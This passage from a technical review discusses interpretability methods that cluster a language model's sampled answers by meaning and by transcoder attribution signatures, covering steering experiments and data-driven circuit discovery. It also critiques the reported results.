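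Chen, Nian and colleagues used the fingerprints to choose one patch per task. Averaged over six settings of the gpt-oss models, the chosen patch solved 48.2% of tasks, compared with 44.9% for a random choice. Choosing the patch whose changed lines overlapped most with the others gave a success rate of 48.0%. Using routing only to break ties in that overlap raised the rate to 48.3%, a gain of 0.3 percentage points over comparing the text alone.

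## Answers grouped by meaning and mechanism together

When a model answers the same question many times, its answers differ in wording and sometimes contradict each other. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) groups such answers by both their meaning and the internal features that support them. The method groups whole sampled answers of up to 20 tokens rather than single tokens. Cho and colleagues keep the two descriptions separate and combine them only in the quantity that the clustering minimises, whereas Kerce concatenated probabilities and attention into one vector.

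### Two descriptions of one answer

The first description is a semantic embedding, which represents the answer's meaning. A separate text-embedding model reads the question and answer together. The embedding is the average of that model's vectors over the answer's tokens, scaled to length 1.

The second is an attribution signature, which relies on transcoders. A transcoder is a trained imitation of a feed-forward block. It turns the block's input $x$ into a long list of features $h$, only a few of them active, and predicts the block's output from that list:

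$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, a transcoder's also describe what the block does with its input.

For every active feature $j$ at every position in the question, Cho and colleagues estimate how much it raises the answer's tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. They multiply the feature's activation by a gradient and average over the answer:

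$$a[j] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde\ell_{y_t}}{\partial h_j}$$

where $\tilde\ell_{y_t}$ is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and its gradients for a three-token answer are 0.3, 0 and −0.15. The products are 0.6, 0 and −0.3, and the average is 0.1. A feature that helps one token and hurts another can therefore look unimportant.

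The activations $h_j$ are the same for all answers to a question, because they are computed from the question alone, before any answer tokens. Two signatures therefore differ only in their gradients, which depend on the words of the answer and on how attention links them to the question, so two paraphrases can get different mechanistic signatures partly because they use different words.

The signature also leaves out indirect effects, which pass through other features, and whatever the transcoders fail to imitate. The second omission can be large. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on some prompts, switching off essentially all the top transcoder features in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did not change the output. The researchers suspected that the transcoders' error carried some of the relevant information.

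### Few groups or accurate groups

Every clustering method has to weigh the number of groups against how well each group describes its members. Cho and colleagues use rate-distortion theory, which treats this as a problem of compression. The rate is the cost of stating which group an answer belongs to, and the distortion is the error made by replacing each answer with the centre of its group. They minimise

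$$\mathcal{L} = H + \beta\,\big[\gamma D_e + (1-\gamma) D_a\big], \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of probability in group $k$. $D_e$ is the average squared distance from an answer's embedding to its group's mean. $D_a$ is the average distance from its signature to the group's median, adding up the absolute differences over all features. More probable answers count for more, after a correction for length.

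The objective has two adjustable parameters. A larger $\beta$ penalizes errors more heavily and so produces more groups. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and the signature, from only the signature at 0 to only meaning at 1.

The question "Where is Lima?" might have four equally likely answers: "Lima is in Peru", "Peru", "Lima is in Ohio" and "Ohio". In this example, the embeddings are (1, 0) for both Peru answers and (0, 1) for both Ohio answers, while the signatures are (1, 1) for full sentences and (1, −1) for bare names. Grouping by meaning therefore pairs answers that name the same place, while grouping by mechanism pairs answers that have the same form. The last two columns give $\mathcal{L}$ for $\beta = 2$.

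| Grouping | $H$ | $D_e$ | $D_a$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Peru / Ohio | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 1.69 | **1.09** |
| Sentences / bare names | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 | **1.19** | 1.49 |
| All separate | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The best grouping follows the mechanism at $\gamma = 0.5$ and the meaning at $\gamma = 0.8$. The switch happens at $\gamma = 2/3$ rather than $1/2$ because the signatures here differ by more than the embeddings do. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.5, lowering $\beta$ to 1 makes one group best, and raising it to 4 makes four groups best.

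The algorithm starts with all the answers in one group and alternates between assigning answers to centres and recomputing the centres. After each round, it splits a group if that reduces the error by more than it increases the entropy, and dissolves a group if that reduces the entropy by more than it increases the error. In the example with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, splitting sentences from bare names reduces the error by 1 and increases the entropy by 0.69, so the algorithm splits them. Splitting the sentences again would reduce the error by 0.25 and increase the entropy by 0.35, so it stops. The algorithm always converges, though not necessarily to the best grouping.

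### How much the meaning view contributes

Cho and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 300 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions with more than one valid interpretation. They sampled 500 different answers to each question and compared the joint clusters with k-means clusters made from either view alone. They chose the number of k-means clusters to give about the same entropy. The joint method had the lowest mixed distortion, $\gamma D_e + (1-\gamma)D_a$, in 94% of settings. The table shows one of these settings, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

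| Clustering | Entropy | Meaning distortion | Signature distortion | Mixed distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 | 4.66 |
| K-means on meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 | 21.10 |
| K-means on signatures | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 | 14.83 |

The mixed distortion is the objective without its entropy term, so a method that minimises the objective should have low mixed distortion. The size of the lead is harder to explain, because k-means on signatures optimises only the similarity of signatures within each cluster, yet its signature distortion is three times that of the joint method.

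Another setting suggests that the figures are not comparable. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the joint method put nearly all the answers to each question in a single group, and the signature distortion was 18.85. K-means with more than one cluster had a distortion of 45.08. Dividing a group can't increase the distortion if each part uses its median as its centre. K-means uses means, but that can at most double the distortion, to 37.7, which is still below 45.08. The two figures must therefore differ in scale, weighting or some other respect, and the 94% may reflect this difference.

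On the smaller Gemma3-4B, where the gap is absent, k-means on signatures had the lowest mixed distortion in four of nine settings. The introduction also mentions a comparison with methods that fuse several views, but the paper reports results only for the two single-view baselines, so it doesn't show that this way of joining the views is better than others, such as concatenating them with suitable weights.

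Judging by the table, meaning also has little influence on the joint clusters. Their meaning distortion is 0.18, the same as for clusters that ignore meaning. The signature distortion is about 50 times as large as the meaning distortion, so equal weights don't give the views equal influence. Meaning accounts for about 2% of the mixed distortion at $\gamma = 0.5$ and only 11% even at $\gamma = 0.9$. Concatenated vectors have the same block-weighting problem, and using separate terms in the objective doesn't remove it.

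Two other settings show the same pattern. With $\beta = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, meaning and signature each have a weight of 0.375. With $\beta = 1.25$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the signature's weight is still 0.375, but the weight on meaning more than doubles to 0.875. The meaning distortion is nevertheless 0.20 in both settings. The entropy is 1.40 in the first and 1.47 in the second, and the signature distortion is 10.7 and 10.4, respectively. In the range tested, raising $\gamma$ mainly weakens the signature term and so reduces the number of groups. Cho and colleagues show a question for which $\gamma = 0.9$ gave groups close to those from meaning alone, but the averages over 300 questions don't show that pattern. Dividing each distortion by its value when all answers are in one group would make $\gamma$ easier to interpret.

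### Whether meaning and mechanism diverge

The k-means results also show how well one view's clusters fit the other view. The mismatch in scale doesn't affect this comparison, which uses only k-means. As the entropy of the k-means clusters rose from about 0.6 to 1.83, clusters based on signatures lowered signature distortion by 35%, and clusters based on meaning lowered it by 18%. Signature clusters lowered meaning distortion by 18%, and meaning clusters lowered it by 32%. Each view's clusters thus reduce the other view's distortion about half as much as that view's own clusters do, so the two views are related but not interchangeable.

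An example shows what the signatures respond to. Cho and colleagues asked "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", and the model made up many different singers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the joint method found three groups. Answers in the first named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, answers in the second named a solo artist without the bold title, and answers in the third named a band and described it. The names varied widely within each group. With $\beta = 0.75$, the band group split into answers that listed a supergroup's members and answers that described a band's genre.

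Cho and colleagues interpret the successive splits as evidence of distinct pathways in the model. A simpler explanation for at least some of the splitting is that the answers are worded differently. Most words in a sentence such as "The song was performed by Dusty Springfield" don't depend on the singer, and the signature averages over all of them. Changing the name therefore affects a few terms in the average, while changing the sentence pattern affects most of them. Clustering the answers by word counts would show how much of the grouping comes from wording. If those clusters matched the signature clusters, answers classed as having the same meaning but different mechanisms would often just be worded differently.

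### Steering towards a group

Cho and colleagues next tested whether the features in a group's signature affect the answers in that group. They took the group's most typical answer, selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions, and changed their activations in the question:

$$\Delta h_j = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a[j])\,h_j$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, this doubles the features that support the answer and removes those that oppose it, and with $\epsilon = -1$ it does the reverse. They then measured the change in the logits of up to ten answers from the group.

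For the answer that supplied the signature, a positive result is almost guaranteed. To a first approximation, the change in its average logit is the sum of each feature's change times its gradient:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j \Delta h_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \epsilon \sum_j |a[j]|$$

This is positive whenever $\epsilon$ is, so the informative part of the test is whether the effect carries over to other answers in the group. The table gives the range of rank correlations between $\epsilon$ and the change in logits across settings. The researchers used 209 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions. The AmbigQA columns cover runs in which the researchers steered supporting and opposing features together.

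| Source of the signature | AmbigQA, Qwen3-8B | AmbigQA, Qwen3-4B | MMLU, Qwen3-4B | MMLU, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer in a joint group | 0.22 to 0.49 | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.31 to 0.52 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Random answer in the same group | 0.12 to 0.34 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Typical answer in a meaning group | −0.20 to 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

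The bottom row is the best evidence that meaning and mechanism diverge. Features that support one answer don't reliably support others with a similar meaning, but in three of the four columns they do support others in the same joint group. Steering failed on MMLU with the larger model, where setting $\epsilon$ to −1 should have made the answers less likely but raised their logits by 4 to 5 on average.

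Comparing the top two rows tests whether a group's typical answer represents it better than a random member does. The typical answer did better with Qwen3-8B on AmbigQA but not with Qwen3-4B, where answers in the same group shared 93% of their top five features. In one Qwen3-8B case, steering with the typical answer, about a show "funded through the production budget", raised the logits of other answers about funding by 0.60. Steering with a random member of the group raised them by only 0.07. That member described the show as a spinoff of *Holmes on Homes* and didn't mention funding, so the answers in the joint group didn't all mean the same thing.

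The steering test lacks the most important baseline here, groups based on signatures alone. Steering uses signatures, so any method that puts similar signatures together should do well. The test therefore supports the use of attribution but doesn't show that adding meaning helps. The measure also compares an answer's logits with the average over the vocabulary, not with other groups, so a change that made every fluent answer more likely would count as a success. Measuring the effect on the other groups would rule this out.

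Cho and colleagues also applied the method to steps of mathematical reasoning in Qwen3-0.6B, steering features in one step and measuring the effect on a later one. The correlation averaged 0.13. It was 0.64 from the first step to the second and 0.27 to 0.50 from the first step to later ones, but close to zero for most other pairs.

### Clustering by attribution alone

Grouping examples by attribution is an older idea. Cho and colleagues credit a 2025 study of sparse feature circuits by Marks, Rager and colleagues with clustering the examples in a dataset by how similar their causally important features were. The aim was to find circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) that recur across a dataset.

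Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use clustering to fix a problem with how researchers usually find circuits. The standard method averages attributions over all examples of a task and keeps the most important connections, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. Researchers then check the circuit by ablating everything outside it. With $m$ as the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

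$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9.

A circuit with high faithfulness can still combine more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, the task of recalling which object is in which box. When Rai and colleagues mixed the two tasks in equal parts, the standard method returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The separate circuits for the two tasks together contained 98% of its connections, so it was mainly a combination of two mechanisms.

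Mechanisms can also differ within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing which box the question asks about, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

Data-driven Circuit Discovery groups the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, it computes an attribution for every connection between components, about 10,000 in GPT-2 and a million in Llama-3.1-8B. It keeps the smallest set of connections that carries 99% of the total attribution and records that set as ones and zeros. It then compresses each record to 20 numbers and groups the examples with k-means. In three mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task, although the method received no task labels.

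Word counts would probably separate these tasks too, since each has its own sentence patterns. The circuits are better evidence because measuring their faithfulness involves ablation. In GPT-2, circuits from clusters of one task's examples had high faithfulness scores on that task and scores near zero on almost all examples of the other. Circuits from random groups of examples worked on both tasks.

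The results were weaker within tasks. Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the known number of variants because the automatic criterion produced too many. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, 87% to 100% of examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. Circuits from the clusters showed a clear boundary between the variants in four of the seven pairs and a weaker boundary in another, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Attribution alone can recover large differences in mechanism without labels, but it does not reliably recover subtler ones.

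### What single tokens would require

Each example that Rai and colleagues cluster is a prompt with one next token to predict, so it is already close to a single token. The two-view objective would need several changes to work on tokens from ordinary text.

The signatures would need coordinates that mean the same thing in every text. Each entry in Cho and colleagues' vector refers to a feature at one position in one question, so it has no counterpart in another text. Summing each feature's attributions over positions would fix this, but "Lima" after a sentence about Peru and "yen" after one about Japan would probably still depend on different features. Connections between components, as used in Data-driven Circuit Discovery, avoid both problems because all texts share them. Susceptibilities, which give one number per component, also avoid both problems.

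The signatures would also have to include features from the text the model has already written. Cho and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, these features accounted for about 55% of the attribution by the thirtieth token of an answer. Neighbouring tokens had similar attributions, but the attributions of tokens more than about ten positions apart were no more alike than those of tokens from two different answers to the same question.

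Computation would be less of an obstacle. The main experiment already involved up to 3 million token-level attributions (300 questions, 500 answers per question and up to 20 tokens per answer), although the prompts were short.

The meaning term is a more basic problem because it rewards groups whose members mean similar things, while a computational mode can include tokens with different meanings. For finding modes, it would be more useful to cluster on attribution alone and then use meaning to check the clusters.

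Researchers would also need an intervention suited to single tokens. The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes one for clusters of raw activations. Its author replaced the activation at the last token with the centre of a cluster, and the model continued the text as if the last token had been the one associated with that cluster, which shows that the centre carries the token's identity. For a computational mode, the replacement would have to change how the model reaches an answer without changing which country the text is about.
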